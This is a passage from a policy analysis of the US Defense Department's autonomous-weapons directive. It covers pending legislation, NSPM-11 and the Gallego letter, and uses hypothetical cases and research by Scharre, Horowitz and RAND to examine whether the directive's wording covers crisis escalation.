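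The draft would give much of the work to the director of operational test and evaluation, who would have to ensure that covered systems function as expected against an enemy who adapts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half in May 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. A smaller office can still set standards and review other people's results, but it will have more difficulty sending its own experts to observe trials. Autonomous weapons need more of this observation than ordinary ones because their faults are harder to predict.

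The draft is not yet law. The committee sent *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to the full Senate on 15 June. The House passed its own version of the authorization act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) describes the vote as largely along party lines. An attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed on a vote of 50 to 46, according to POGO, a military spending watchdog. By 18 September the two chambers were about to negotiate a joint text, and the Senate could enter those talks with only the committee's version.

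In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists House texts but no joint agreement. These are weak signs that the negotiations had not finished by early December 2026. The provisions on autonomous weapons could still change or be dropped.

### The president's order

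President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026, while the Senate committee was still working on its draft. The White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required the department to review it every year. Yearly reviews would let the department respond quickly to new technology, but a program that takes five years to develop a weapon might have to follow several versions of the rules.

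The new directive has to fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy requires agencies to speed up their use of AI and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which some officials might take to include the senior review. But it also requires agencies to ensure that any AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

Two of these terms could be demanding for weapons. The memorandum defines robustness to include maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". A drone trained to recognize trucks in a desert would have to keep working if its unit moved to a forest. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Taken literally, this would rule out an AI weapon that nobody can contact after launch. The 2023 text allows such a weapon if it passes its reviews. Officials may well decide that the memorandum was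 not meant to go that far, because its main aim is faster adoption.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no adversary or company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The 2023 text already calls for protection against interference by unauthorized parties, and the next version might apply this explicitly to a weapon's own supplier. The memorandum does not mention unintended engagements, escalation or human judgment over the use of force. A classified annex was also due within 90 days, so some of the policy may never become public.

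The 90-day deadline allowed about 62 working days, while the department's ordinary process takes about 160 working days once a draft exists. Even with a draft finished on the day Trump signed the order, the usual process would have run until late January 2027. Just Security argued in July that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul, and an update was about as much as the department could have completed in 90 days.

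### Senator Gallego's letter

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, objected to both the deadline and the emphasis on speed. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that significantly weakening safeguards and reviews in the revision could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also wrote that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there, which gives adversaries a reason to cause such an accident.

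Suppose American drones guard a port in an allied country. An enemy finds a radio signal that makes the drones mistake fishing boats for attack boats, and transmits it on a holiday when the harbor is full. The drones kill thirty local fishermen, and the allied government, facing street protests, orders the Americans to leave. Without firing a shot, the enemy has used one fault to close a base that it might not have been able to destroy with missiles.

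Under the 2023 text, the false signal causes a failure and the deaths make it an unintended engagement. The directive also requires tests against enemy countermeasures, but a tester who thinks of these as ways to protect the enemy's own forces would probably look for signals that hide an attack boat, not signals that make a fishing boat look like one. Gallego's point is a reason to test for both.

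The senator asked whether the department had assessed this danger and how it was balancing rapid adoption against it. He asked whether and how often the department had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which handles much of the Pentagon's work on such weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June.

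His letter treats the political result of an accident as a military risk in its own right, which Military Standard 882E does not. But it is about how allies might react, and doesn't address what a rival might do if an American weapon attacked its forces. Losing a base is also different from escalation, and might even end a confrontation sooner.

### The missing update

The department has meanwhile begun to reorganize its forces around these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first stage of readiness by 1 October 2027. Officials were to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of 2026. They wrote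 that the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

A command that buys its own drones might have to submit them to the senior reviewers itself, which the Army, Navy and Air Force now mostly do. A revised directive would be the natural place to settle this, but Vincent's list of milestones doesn't include one.

On 6 December 2026, three months after the president's deadline, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. The department may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it. If it did issue one, Section 251 would have required it to notify the defense committees within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know of changes that the public does not. Until the department publishes a new text, the public cannot check whether it has altered its definitions of failure and unintended engagement, loosened the reviews or added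 anything about escalation.

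## Whether the wording covers escalation in a crisis

The 2012 text of the directive, including its enclosures and glossary, does not contain the words "escalation", "crisis", "stability", "deterrence", "nuclear" or "provocation". The 2017 copy and the 2023 text do not contain them either.

| Term (glossary headings included) | 2012 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| escalation, crisis, stability, deterrence, nuclear, provocation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
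| failure(s) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| unintended engagement(s) | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| adversary, adversaries, adversarial | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The last row is more informative than the zeros. Every mention of an adversary concerns someone who might stop the weapon from working properly, for example by jamming or deceiving it, rather than a government deciding how to respond to what the weapon has done.

The term "unintended engagement" is slightly rarer in the 2023 directive because the drafters shortened a phrase. The 2012 text uses "failures that could lead to unintended engagements" nine times, while the 2023 text uses it once and otherwise refers only to "failures". Despite the shorter wording, the 2023 duty to minimize failures concerns only unintended engagements. If a navigation fault carries an armed drone into foreign airspace, for example, the drone has failed, but if it doesn't fire, the incursion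 falls outside the duty even if it alarms the neighboring country.

Several clauses in the directive could limit escalation without using the word.

### Clauses that could cover escalation

The clause most likely to cover escalation is the one on the "potential consequences of an unintended engagement". Both versions require designers to match a weapon's safety features, controls and security to those consequences, and reviewers to check that the tests match them too. Because neither glossary defines "consequences", a reviewer could ask which foreign ships and aircraft the weapon is most likely to hit by mistake, and how their governments would respond. A gun might then need stronger safeguards for patrols off a rival's coast than for convoys in mid-ocean, even with the same error rate. But nobody is required to count foreign retaliation as a consequence, and the severity scale in Military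 Standard 882E has no category for it. The clause also does not cover engagements that a commander intended.

A reviewer applying the clause on time and area could ask whether a commander can keep the weapon 30 kilometers away from a disputed island, and whether it will stay away if it loses its satellite signal. The 2023 phrase "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" could also cover a maximum number of shots, or a rule that the weapon must seek operator input before attacking anything with a crew. Limits like these can stop a clash from growing. But the text only requires the weapon to complete its engagements within the limits its users intended, and doesn't require commanders to consider a rival's reaction when choosing those limits. A drone that circles over the island without firing may not violate the clause, because it has no engagement to complete.

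Everyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons must follow the applicable rules of engagement, which often address escalation. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a manual for US military lawyers, one purpose of such rules is to ensure that American actions "do not trigger undesired escalation". In 2023 the department extended the fielding check to rules that are "reasonably expected to be applicable". A reviewer could therefore ask whether a crew could use the weapon under the rules for a peacetime standoff, which might require a warning before the first shot. If the weapon has no way to give a warning, the reviewer has a reason to refuse it. However, the directive does not require any of the rules to address escalation.

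The duty to follow "applicable treaties" has the same limitation. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns at each other's passing ships. An automatic gun that turned toward every passing ship could have broken the agreement without firing.

Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior". A reviewer could ask them to simulate a fleet of the weapons against an opponent whose weapons are also automatic, and to look for exchanges of fire that neither side ordered. But testers may choose which situations to simulate. The only opponent they must include is one who tries to defeat the weapon, so they can leave out a rival whose drones merely react to American drones. Such a simulation would also be difficult. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a 2019 report by outside advisers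 to the Pentagon, adequate tests "may in fact be impossible" even for the department's own layered AI systems, because there are too many situations to simulate. Testing against a rival's systems would be harder still, since the testers would have to guess how those systems work.

The board proposed that people or automatic safeguards should be able to deactivate AI systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* reports that some members had argued that an earlier draft, which did not specify human or automated deactivation, left too much to chance. The board also advised the department to consider the "escalatory dynamics" that might result from unintended interactions with an adversary's systems. But the principle the department adopted in 2020, and repeated in the 2023 text, omits escalation and mentions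 only "unintended behavior".

The absence of "escalatory" from the adopted principle probably matters less than it seems to. The adopted wording still covers AI that escalates a conflict by misbehaving, because that behavior is unintended. Neither wording clearly covers AI that escalates a conflict by doing exactly what its designers wanted. The adopted principle is broader in one respect, because it calls for AI that can avoid "unintended consequences", while the board had proposed "unintended harm or disruption". An unwanted war is certainly an unintended consequence, but a drone's sensors cannot detect that a foreign cabinet has decided to retaliate, so a reviewer could hardly demand proof that the drone meets this standard. If "escalatory" had stayed in the principle, the two offices that turn the principles into testable requirements would at least have had to work out what it meant.

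The under secretary for policy could raise escalation without relying on any of these clauses. The checklists specify what reviewers must verify, but the directive does not require them to approve a weapon that passes every item, so the under secretary could refuse one because it would alarm a rival. The under secretary also issues guidance on applying the directive, and could probably use it to request an escalation assessment for every reviewed weapon without amending the text. The Defense Innovation Board apparently thought the subject suited this office, since it recommended that the office invest in research on AI's "escalatory dynamics" and its effects on strategic stability. But the directive does not require the under secretary to consider escalation.

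The Working Group must help the reviewers consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests", and one of its members represents the Joint Staff's directorate for strategy, plans and policy. A reviewer could ask that member how a weapon would affect plans for a standoff. Avoiding an unwanted war is presumably one of the department's interests, but so is getting weapons to the troops quickly, and the text does not specify which interests are relevant. The directorate's seat is also only weak evidence that the drafters were thinking about escalation, because Scharre describes such broad membership as "fairly typical" of the department's internal processes.

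### Five cases

The five cases below are hypothetical. Each takes place during a crisis in which neither government wants a wider war.

| Case | Failure? | Unintended engagement? | Does the wording cover the escalation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malfunctioning weapon hits a rival's warship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weapon destroys the right radar, and the crisis widens | No | No | No |
| Two sides' uncrewed boats react to each other | Arguable | Arguable | Partly |
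| An uncrewed vessel defends itself under an exemption | No | No | Partly, without a senior review |
| An unarmed drone or advisory software sets off the exchange | Outside the directive | Depends on the mistake | Mostly not |

In one hypothetical case, an American loitering munition is searching for a target barge during an exercise when a coding error makes it dive at a rival's frigate instead. The strike kills eleven sailors, and the rival's navy fires back. The error is a failure and the strike is an unintended engagement, so all the duties to design, test and monitor the weapon apply. The return fire is a consequence of the strike in any ordinary sense of the word. These duties reduce the risk of accidental escalation even if the engineers never think about it, because they make the weapon less likely to hit the wrong ship and start a war.

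The directive is less useful after the strike, when American officials need to persuade the rival that it was an accident. The 2023 requirement for auditable technology might help, because engineers could find the error in the weapon's records. But the drafters presumably had American inspectors in mind, and the department might not want to show a rival how the weapon selects its targets.

After a limited exchange of fire with a rival, an American commander sends a drone to destroy a particular coastal radar that is guiding missiles toward US ships. The drone destroys the radar on time, as intended, and nobody dies. But the commander did not know that the rival also uses the radar to watch for nuclear attacks. The rival's leaders conclude that the United States is blinding them before a nuclear strike, so they put their nuclear forces on alert.

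The drone performed as intended and designed and hit the intended target. Under the directive's definitions, there was therefore no failure and no unintended engagement, so the clause on consequences does not apply.

The case would be less clear if the commander had ordered the drone to find and destroy any radar of that type. One could then argue that nobody intended to attack that particular radar, though it is more natural to say that the commander intended to attack all of them. Accepting the argument would have an odd result, because the directive would cover the strike when the commander knew little about the target but not when the commander had chosen it individually, even though the rival would react the same way.

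Suppose the US Navy and a rival navy both patrol a strait with armed uncrewed boats. The American boats are programmed to treat a vessel as hostile if it points a fire-control radar (the kind that aims weapons) at them and turns toward them. The rival's boats are programmed to respond to such a radar by switching on their own and turning to face the source. An American boat briefly tests its radar, and the beam sweeps across a rival boat, which responds as programmed. The American boat classifies the rival boat as hostile and fires. Within a minute, other boats on both sides are firing too.

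Each boat followed its rules, and the definitions allow the first shot to be classed as either an intended or an unintended engagement. The American commander had approved fire at vessels that behaved this way, which suggests the engagement was intended. But the commander presumably meant to target attackers, and the rival boat was not attacking. On that view, the first shot resulted from a misidentification, like the Patriot's classification of a British jet as a missile, and the engagement was unintended.

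The duty to analyze emergent behavior fits this case best, but American testers have access only to the American software. Suppose, with invented figures, that this software sends an average of 1.2 boats for every rival boat, and the rival's software sends 0.7 boats for every American one. In each round of action and reaction, the number of rival boats changes by a factor of 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. If an incident begins with four rival boats, only about one is involved after eight rounds. If the rival then updates its software to send 1.1 boats instead of 0.7, the factor rises to 1.32, and an incident that begins with four rival boats involves about 37 after eight rounds. The American software is the same in both situations, so testers cannot tell which one the Navy will face by testing that software alone.

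Under the 2023 monitoring clause, the rival's update could count as a change in the operating environment that calls for more tests, but the department would first have to learn of it. Supervision might not help much either, because an operator who sees an apparent attack and has a few seconds to decide has little reason to stop the boat from firing back.

**An exempt vessel.** Chinese sailors took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea in December 2016, and China returned it five days later. Suppose four sailors from a rival state approach an armed uncrewed American vessel in disputed waters, using a small boat to try to tow it away. The vessel's gun identifies the boat as a threat and destroys it while an operator ashore watches without intervening.

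If the commander meant the gun to stop boats that tried to seize the vessel, there was no failure or unintended engagement. The boat also counts as materiel despite the sailors in it, at least on a literal reading, so the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels applies, even against a slow attempt to tow the vessel. The Navy could therefore field the gun without asking the under secretary for policy what might happen if it fired in disputed waters.

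The remaining safeguards are the operator and the rules of engagement. The Navy must certify that operators have trained for the rules they can reasonably expect, and those rules might forbid killing people to save an empty vessel. The directive does not require such a restriction, though a careful commander would probably want one.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off, saying they would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The incident suggests that leaders may find restraint easier when the aircraft shot down had no crew.

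But suppose a navigation fault carries a drone like this across a border, the neighboring country shoots it down, and the United States does retaliate, with missiles that hit their intended targets. The directive does not cover the navigation fault, because the drone is unarmed. It does cover many of the missiles, but none of them causes an unintended engagement.

The 2023 text also excludes advisory software that is not part of a weapon system, but it may still cover a strike that follows the software's advice. If the software labels a ferry as a missile boat and a crew sinks it, the sinking is an unintended engagement, because nobody meant to attack a ferry. If the software correctly identifies a missile boat but wrongly predicts that it is about to fire, sinking it could also start a war, but it would not be an unintended engagement, because the crew sank the boat it meant to sink.

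### The intended target and the rival's interpretation

The results differ because the directive classifies an engagement by what Americans intended, while escalation depends on what a foreign government believes. Investigators can examine orders and question the crew to find out whether a strike was an unintended engagement. Predicting whether it will escalate a conflict requires knowing how the rival interprets it, which may depend on the rival's secret plans, domestic politics or fears about what comes next.

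The crew of the rival's frigate cannot tell whether a munition dived because of a coding error or because an American captain aimed it at them.

Making weapons more reliable can make an accident harder to explain. Suppose a rival thinks that deliberate and accidental American strikes each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on a given day. If a missile hits its ship, the rival should consider the two explanations equally likely. If better engineering cuts the chance of an accident to 1 in 100,000, and the rival knows this, it should be about 99 percent sure that the strike was deliberate. Reliability is still worth having, because accidents become a hundred times rarer while the rival's suspicion after each one only about doubles. But each remaining accident is more dangerous, and the department would not detect this by counting wrong targets.

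A rival's interpretation can also change while the weapon stays the same. A government might tolerate the loss of a surveillance drone in March, promise its public in April that it will respond to the next loss, and then have to do so when it loses another in May. The American weapon still selects the same targets with the same error rate. Reviewers must check that a regime exists to monitor changes that could contribute to failures, but the April promise does not make a failure more likely.

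### The argument from commander's intent

One could object that the directive already covers all of this through the commander's intent. A commander in a standoff almost always wants it to end without a wider war. A strike that starts one contradicts that intent, so on this reading the directive treats it as something to prevent. The passage about undesired escalation in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* supports the objection, because it shows that military lawyers already regard avoiding a wider war as part of the instructions for using force.

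The definition of an unintended engagement does not support this reading. Its main clause concerns people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". A commander who wants peace can still intend to destroy a particular drone, and destroying it would then not meet that clause. The phrase "commander's intent" appears later, as one of the limits on acceptable collateral damage. Retaliation by a rival is not collateral damage, because the American weapon does not inflict it.

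The definition of failure includes a system's inability to perform "as intended", which refers to the system's functions. A weapon that works properly has therefore probably not failed if its strike starts a war, even if the commander intended it to help prevent one. Otherwise a weapon's performance would depend on the outcome of the whole operation, and a rifle that fired perfectly in a lost battle would also have failed. Engineers could not design or test a weapon against such a broad standard.

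The objection is more convincing when applied to the limits on engagements, which must match the commander's intentions. A commander who worries about escalation can forbid attacks within 20 kilometers of a rival's coast or require an operator's approval before the weapon fires at a crewed ship. The directive then requires the weapon to stay within those limits or consult its operator, and engineers can test whether it does.

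However, someone has to translate the wish into those restrictions, because current weapons cannot reliably follow an instruction such as "do not start a war". The commander who destroyed the coastal radar would have put it off limits if they had known that the rival used it to watch for nuclear attacks. A policy that relies on commanders' intentions will therefore miss many cases of inadvertent escalation.

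Rules of engagement can help, because the lawyers, planners and senior commanders who write them may know more about the rival than the commander on the scene. But the people writing the rules can choose only among the things a weapon can do. Suppose the rules for a standoff require a warning before a ship fires at an approaching boat, and the ship's automatic gun cannot give one. The captain would have to switch off the automatic mode, and might then be unable to stop a sudden attack by twenty boats. Engineers could have added a loudspeaker and a delay years earlier if someone had asked about standoffs during the design review. The directive allows reviewers to ask about standoffs but does not require them to.

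## Why escalation was left out, and whether it should be added

Paul Scharre, who led the drafting in 2012, and Michael Horowitz, whose office led the 2023 revision, have both written about how autonomous weapons could start or widen a war. Neither appears to have explained publicly why the directive does not mention escalation, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from what they said about its purpose, what they wrote elsewhere and the two versions themselves.

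### Scharre on accidents in a crisis

By 2016 Scharre had moved from the Pentagon to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he lists three possible results when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target: civilian deaths, friendly deaths and "unintended escalation in a crisis". He therefore treats escalation as one consequence of the failures the directive tries to prevent.

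His argument rests on "damage potential", the harm a weapon can do between the moment it starts to go wrong and the moment a person can stop it. Damage potential grows with the weapon's range, its ammunition and the time it spends out of contact. A person who has to approve every shot can stop after the first mistake. An autonomous weapon may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, other weapons with the same software may do the same, and a government would find it much harder to apologize for many mistaken strikes than for one.

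Scharre also describes a case that fits the directive's definitions less well, a reusable drone that can patrol a disputed area before any fighting has started. Anyone who launches a Harpy has already decided to use force, because a Harpy cannot return after launch. But if a reusable drone is armed and fully autonomous, Scharre writes, its owner may have delegated "the decision to initiate hostilities itself". The drone could destroy a legitimate military target when its operator wanted no engagement.

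For Scharre, then, an engagement can be unintended because of its timing, even if the weapon hits the right kind of object. The definition in the directive's glossary depends only on whether commanders or operators intended the object as a target, and someone who programmed the drone to attack such objects arguably did. If the other drafters in 2012 shared Scharre's broader understanding, they may have thought that "unintended engagement" covered more routes to escalation than the definition literally does.

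He also uses the Cold War to show how hard it can be to explain a mistake to a rival. In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve more than five. Soviet leaders could have called Washington on the hotline, but they could not have trusted a denial, because a government that had launched an attack would also have denied it. An American president who called a rival to say that a drone had fired by mistake would face the same problem.

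Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, a talk about his book of the same name, asked what an uncrewed Navy ship worth $20 million should do if an enemy jams its communications and tries to board it. Nobody is there to decide whether to shoot, so engineers have to program the ship's response beforehand. In effect, they decide how far the ship may escalate, perhaps years before the crisis.

Scharre also explained why such weapons have been rare. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship missile that could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. Crews had only a few of these expensive missiles and little reason to risk wasting one by launching it without knowing where the ships were. The Navy retired the missile in the 1990s. A drone that finds nothing can come back, which removes this reason for restraint, so armed searches during a standoff could become more common.

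### Horowitz on speed and control

Horowitz approached the subject through deterrence, the effort to discourage an attack by making the attacker expect to lose too much. In *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk based on his 2019 article, he says autonomous weapons may speed up operations and reduce human control over choices in battle, and considers how each change could affect arms races, crises and wars already under way.

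Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, restates the argument about speed. A government may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders would have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch its missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, or authorize lower-ranking commanders in advance to launch them. Either policy makes a false alarm more dangerous. Fear of fast weapons is enough to produce this result, even if none of them ever malfunctions or fires, so better testing would not prevent it.

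Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, add automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, as another possible cause of unintended escalation. They also expect properly used autonomous systems to bring benefits, such as fewer accidents and more time for leaders to decide.

Horowitz and Scharre came closest to describing the gap in the directive in their joint paper *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021). They warn that AI systems could endanger stability even if militaries solve every problem of safety and security. A soldier can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous system follows its programming. It may therefore do something its commander would not have wanted a person to do in the same situation, even if nothing has malfunctioned.

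The paper describes two further problems that do not depend on a malfunction. Leaders who agree to a ceasefire may be unable to recall weapons that have no radio link. (Similarly, in 1815 armies fought the Battle of New Orleans because news of the peace treaty had not reached them.) A rival may also be unable to tell whether an autonomous weapon's shot was a deliberate message from the other government. Horowitz and Scharre note that human forces cause both problems too, but they expect autonomy to complicate them.

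This paper appeared two years before the 2023 text, so the omission of escalation cannot be due to ignorance of the subject. In his detailed notes on the new text, Scharre praises or questions many clauses but does not list escalation as missing.

### What wargames can show

Researchers have few real clashes between autonomous forces to study, so much of the evidence comes from wargames, in which people play leaders or commanders in an invented conflict. The best-known is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). Its players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces in a conventional conflict and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

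In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players also changed the systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. A crisis could plausibly escalate out of control this way, because a setting that makes a threat credible may also remove the pause in which a player could reconsider. If real commanders did the same, a war could widen even though the weapons worked as intended.

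The researchers also found that crewed systems seemed better at deterring an opponent, perhaps because an attack on them puts lives at risk. But replacing them with uncrewed systems did not necessarily make a country look less committed to its allies. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate.

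These results show that autonomous weapons could cause escalation, but one game cannot show how likely that is, or whether the same players would have escalated with crewed forces. A game's designers also have to decide how its imaginary machines behave, and those choices can partly determine the outcome. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. Burgess Laird, one of its authors, wrote in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that the effect of AI on future battlefields "remains opaque".

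Later work has mostly repeated the warning. According to Breaking Defense (2024), a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution led to a call for rules on how uncrewed American craft should avoid collisions with Chinese ones. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that heavy use of these weapons would make it easier for major powers to start a conflict with each other, because leaders would expect to lose fewer soldiers. This danger is separate from machine speed. The Global Hawk incident of 2019 is evidence that uncrewed aircraft can also limit escalation, since the United States called off a strike on Iran after losing an aircraft with no one aboard.

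Horowitz's 2026 article gives the best case against alarm. He argues that militaries have reasons to avoid the most dangerous uses of AI, because they want weapons that work and their leaders dislike giving up control over how a conflict escalates. He thinks the evidence does not yet support "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about how better algorithms affect nuclear stability. He also argues that people tend to overrate a technology early in its life, when it is least reliable. If that is true of autonomous weapons, the first ones to reach the senior reviewers may be the ones for which questions about escalation matter most.

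### Possible reasons for the omission

The drafters' statements best support the explanation that escalation was left out because of the kind of document they were writing. Scharre said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?* that the directive "lays out this process" for reviewing weapons but does not provide an overarching policy on autonomy and human control. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, also saw it mainly as a procedure for testing new systems. If the drafters thought of it this way, they could easily have left escalation to war plans and rules of engagement, though neither man said so.

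However, the directive also covers the use of weapons, and since 2023 reviewers have had to consider how commanders plan to use them. The other public documents also address escalation less fully than this explanation suggests. The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy three weeks after the 2023 text took effect, and sixty countries have endorsed it. Horowitz classes the declaration as a confidence-building measure, a step that helps rivals avoid a war neither wants. But it does not mention escalation, and its measures concern matters such as legal review, senior oversight, testing and safeguards against failure.

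American statements on nuclear weapons address the most extreme form of escalation by saying that humans must take part in the decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. These commitments do not cover a clash between patrol boats that might eventually lead to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The rules of engagement can cover such a clash, but many of them are secret.

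The drafters may also have thought that preventing unintended engagements would prevent most of the escalation that worried them. Before the revision, Kahn wrote in *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* that the directive aimed to reduce accidents, including ones that might lead to "unintended conflict or inadvertent escalation". Scharre followed the same logic in his 2016 paper, citing the directive's requirements as a way to make failures less likely. This seems the most plausible explanation for the 2012 text, although Scharre's paper is only indirect evidence of what the drafters thought, since it came more than three years later. The explanation is less convincing for 2023, because by then Horowitz and Scharre had explained how a weapon could cause escalation without malfunctioning.

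The revision's modest aims probably do more to explain why the 2023 text leaves out escalation. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in May 2022 that the directive's "fundamental approach" was still sound, and the following January he presented the new text as a clarification rather than a major change. The department also had little experience that might have exposed a gap. According to Kahn, by 2022 nobody had even proposed a weapon that needed the review. But the department still added duties to monitor weapons and reprogram them quickly, and it exempted the defense of uncrewed vessels, so it could have added a line on escalation if its leaders had considered the matter urgent.

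Reviewers can raise escalation even if the checklist omits it, but that is a weak reason to leave it out. Officials might offer that reason, though there is no sign that the drafters relied on it. Reviewers could also have asked about risks to non-targets before 2023, yet the department added that item to the checklist. Horowitz said that the working group would "put the paper package together" for senior officials. Busy staff preparing that package will probably start with the items on the checklist, and may never consider escalation if it isn't listed.

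The drafters may instead have doubted that anyone could test a single weapon for escalation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) shows why this would be difficult. Testers cannot see a rival's software, and experience with older systems may not help, because both sides keep replacing their systems. A military cannot simply make its weapons perfectly predictable, since a more adaptable enemy could exploit that. These are good reasons not to require a maximum probability of escalation, but weaker reasons not to ask about escalation at all, because the department already asks about "appropriate levels of human judgment" without putting a number on them.

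The most likely explanation therefore differs between the two versions. In 2012, the drafters wrote a review process aimed at failures and probably saw escalation as one possible result of a failure. In 2023, the drafters knew of other routes to escalation but were revising a policy they considered sound. Only the department's internal drafts and comments could confirm this.

### What an escalation criterion could ask

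Nobody seems to have proposed exact wording for an escalation item in the directive's checklists. The closest is RAND's advice to evaluate the escalatory potential of new systems and of new operating concepts, meaning plans for how forces will use them. This advice fits the directive's two reviews quite well. The first comes before formal development, when engineers can still change the design cheaply, and the second comes before fielding, when the service should know where and how it will use the weapon. The AWARE Act would instead have required a yearly assessment of AI-enabled weapons, which could catch changes in world politics but might come too late to affect a design.

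In a 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggest rules of the road for autonomous systems, markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, areas that such systems may not enter, and talks between militaries about how their systems will behave. Horowitz has since proposed an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modeled on the 1972 agreement about incidents at sea. The directive cannot bind a rival, but reviewers could check that an American weapon can follow such rules.

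The questions below show what a criterion based on these concerns might look like.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | Which foreign forces will the weapon probably meet outside a war? | Do the planned deployments still match that list? |
| Alternatives to firing | Can it warn, wait or withdraw? | Have crews practiced this in a simulated standoff? |
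| Recall | What will it do if it loses contact during a truce? | How quickly could crews recall it in trials, including under jamming? |
| Limits | Can a commander put areas or crewed targets off limits? | Which limits will apply in peacetime, in a crisis and in war? |
| Opposing machines | How might it react to a rival's automatic systems? | What happened in games in which both sides' systems worked properly? |
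| Signals | Could a rival mistake its routine behavior for an attack? | Should anyone tell the rival how it behaves, and through what channel? |

The question about recall shows how the criterion could change a design. A radar-hunting drone that can patrol for six hours without contact might keep attacking for five hours after a ceasefire agreed one hour into its patrol. Engineers could make its permission to attack expire every 30 minutes unless a commander renews it, which would cut the delay to at most 30 minutes. But an enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming its radio for that long. The engineers might settle on a 30-minute limit for a standoff and a six-hour limit for war, with a switch that only a senior commander can set before launch. The criterion would require someone to consider these limits while the software is still easy to change, though it would not determine which limits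 are right.

Three recent critiques of the directive propose other changes and do not discuss escalation. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, wanted a revision every two or three years and a shared vocabulary. Just Security called in 2026 for definitions that fit new kinds of targets and systems. In the same year, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argued in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the directive should treat software that selects targets and directs other weapons as an autonomous weapon in its own right. Their proposal would still affect escalation indirectly, because software that commands hundreds of drones could widen a clash much faster than any single drone could.

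### Objections to a criterion

One objection to adding escalation is that the term is too vague. Almost any weapon could escalate some conflict, and a reviewer who disliked a weapon could always imagine a war it might start. Governments also sometimes want escalation. Scharre notes that states may take deliberate risks to deter or coerce an opponent. A rule against escalatory weapons would therefore be a bad one. A better rule would require a service to assess how a weapon might cause *unintended* escalation and to give commanders practical ways to limit it. Reviewers can check whether a drone has a recall function or whether a service has run a wargame, even if they disagree about what a foreign government would do.

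The second objection is delay. Bondar and Mande write that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every autonomous weapon it uses in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. If reviews keep a useful weapon out of service, soldiers may die for lack of it, and an enemy may see an opportunity to attack. Annett and Giordano defend slower human decisions because they allow "more accurate discernment", but they are writing about decisions during operations, not reviews that might take months. A better reply is that a few wargames need not take long compared with a weapon's development, and the service could run them while engineers work on other things. In an emergency, the existing waiver would still be available. The burden would be greater for cheap drones whose software changes every few weeks, so the service should be able to reuse an assessment until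 the weapon's behavior or mission changes substantially.

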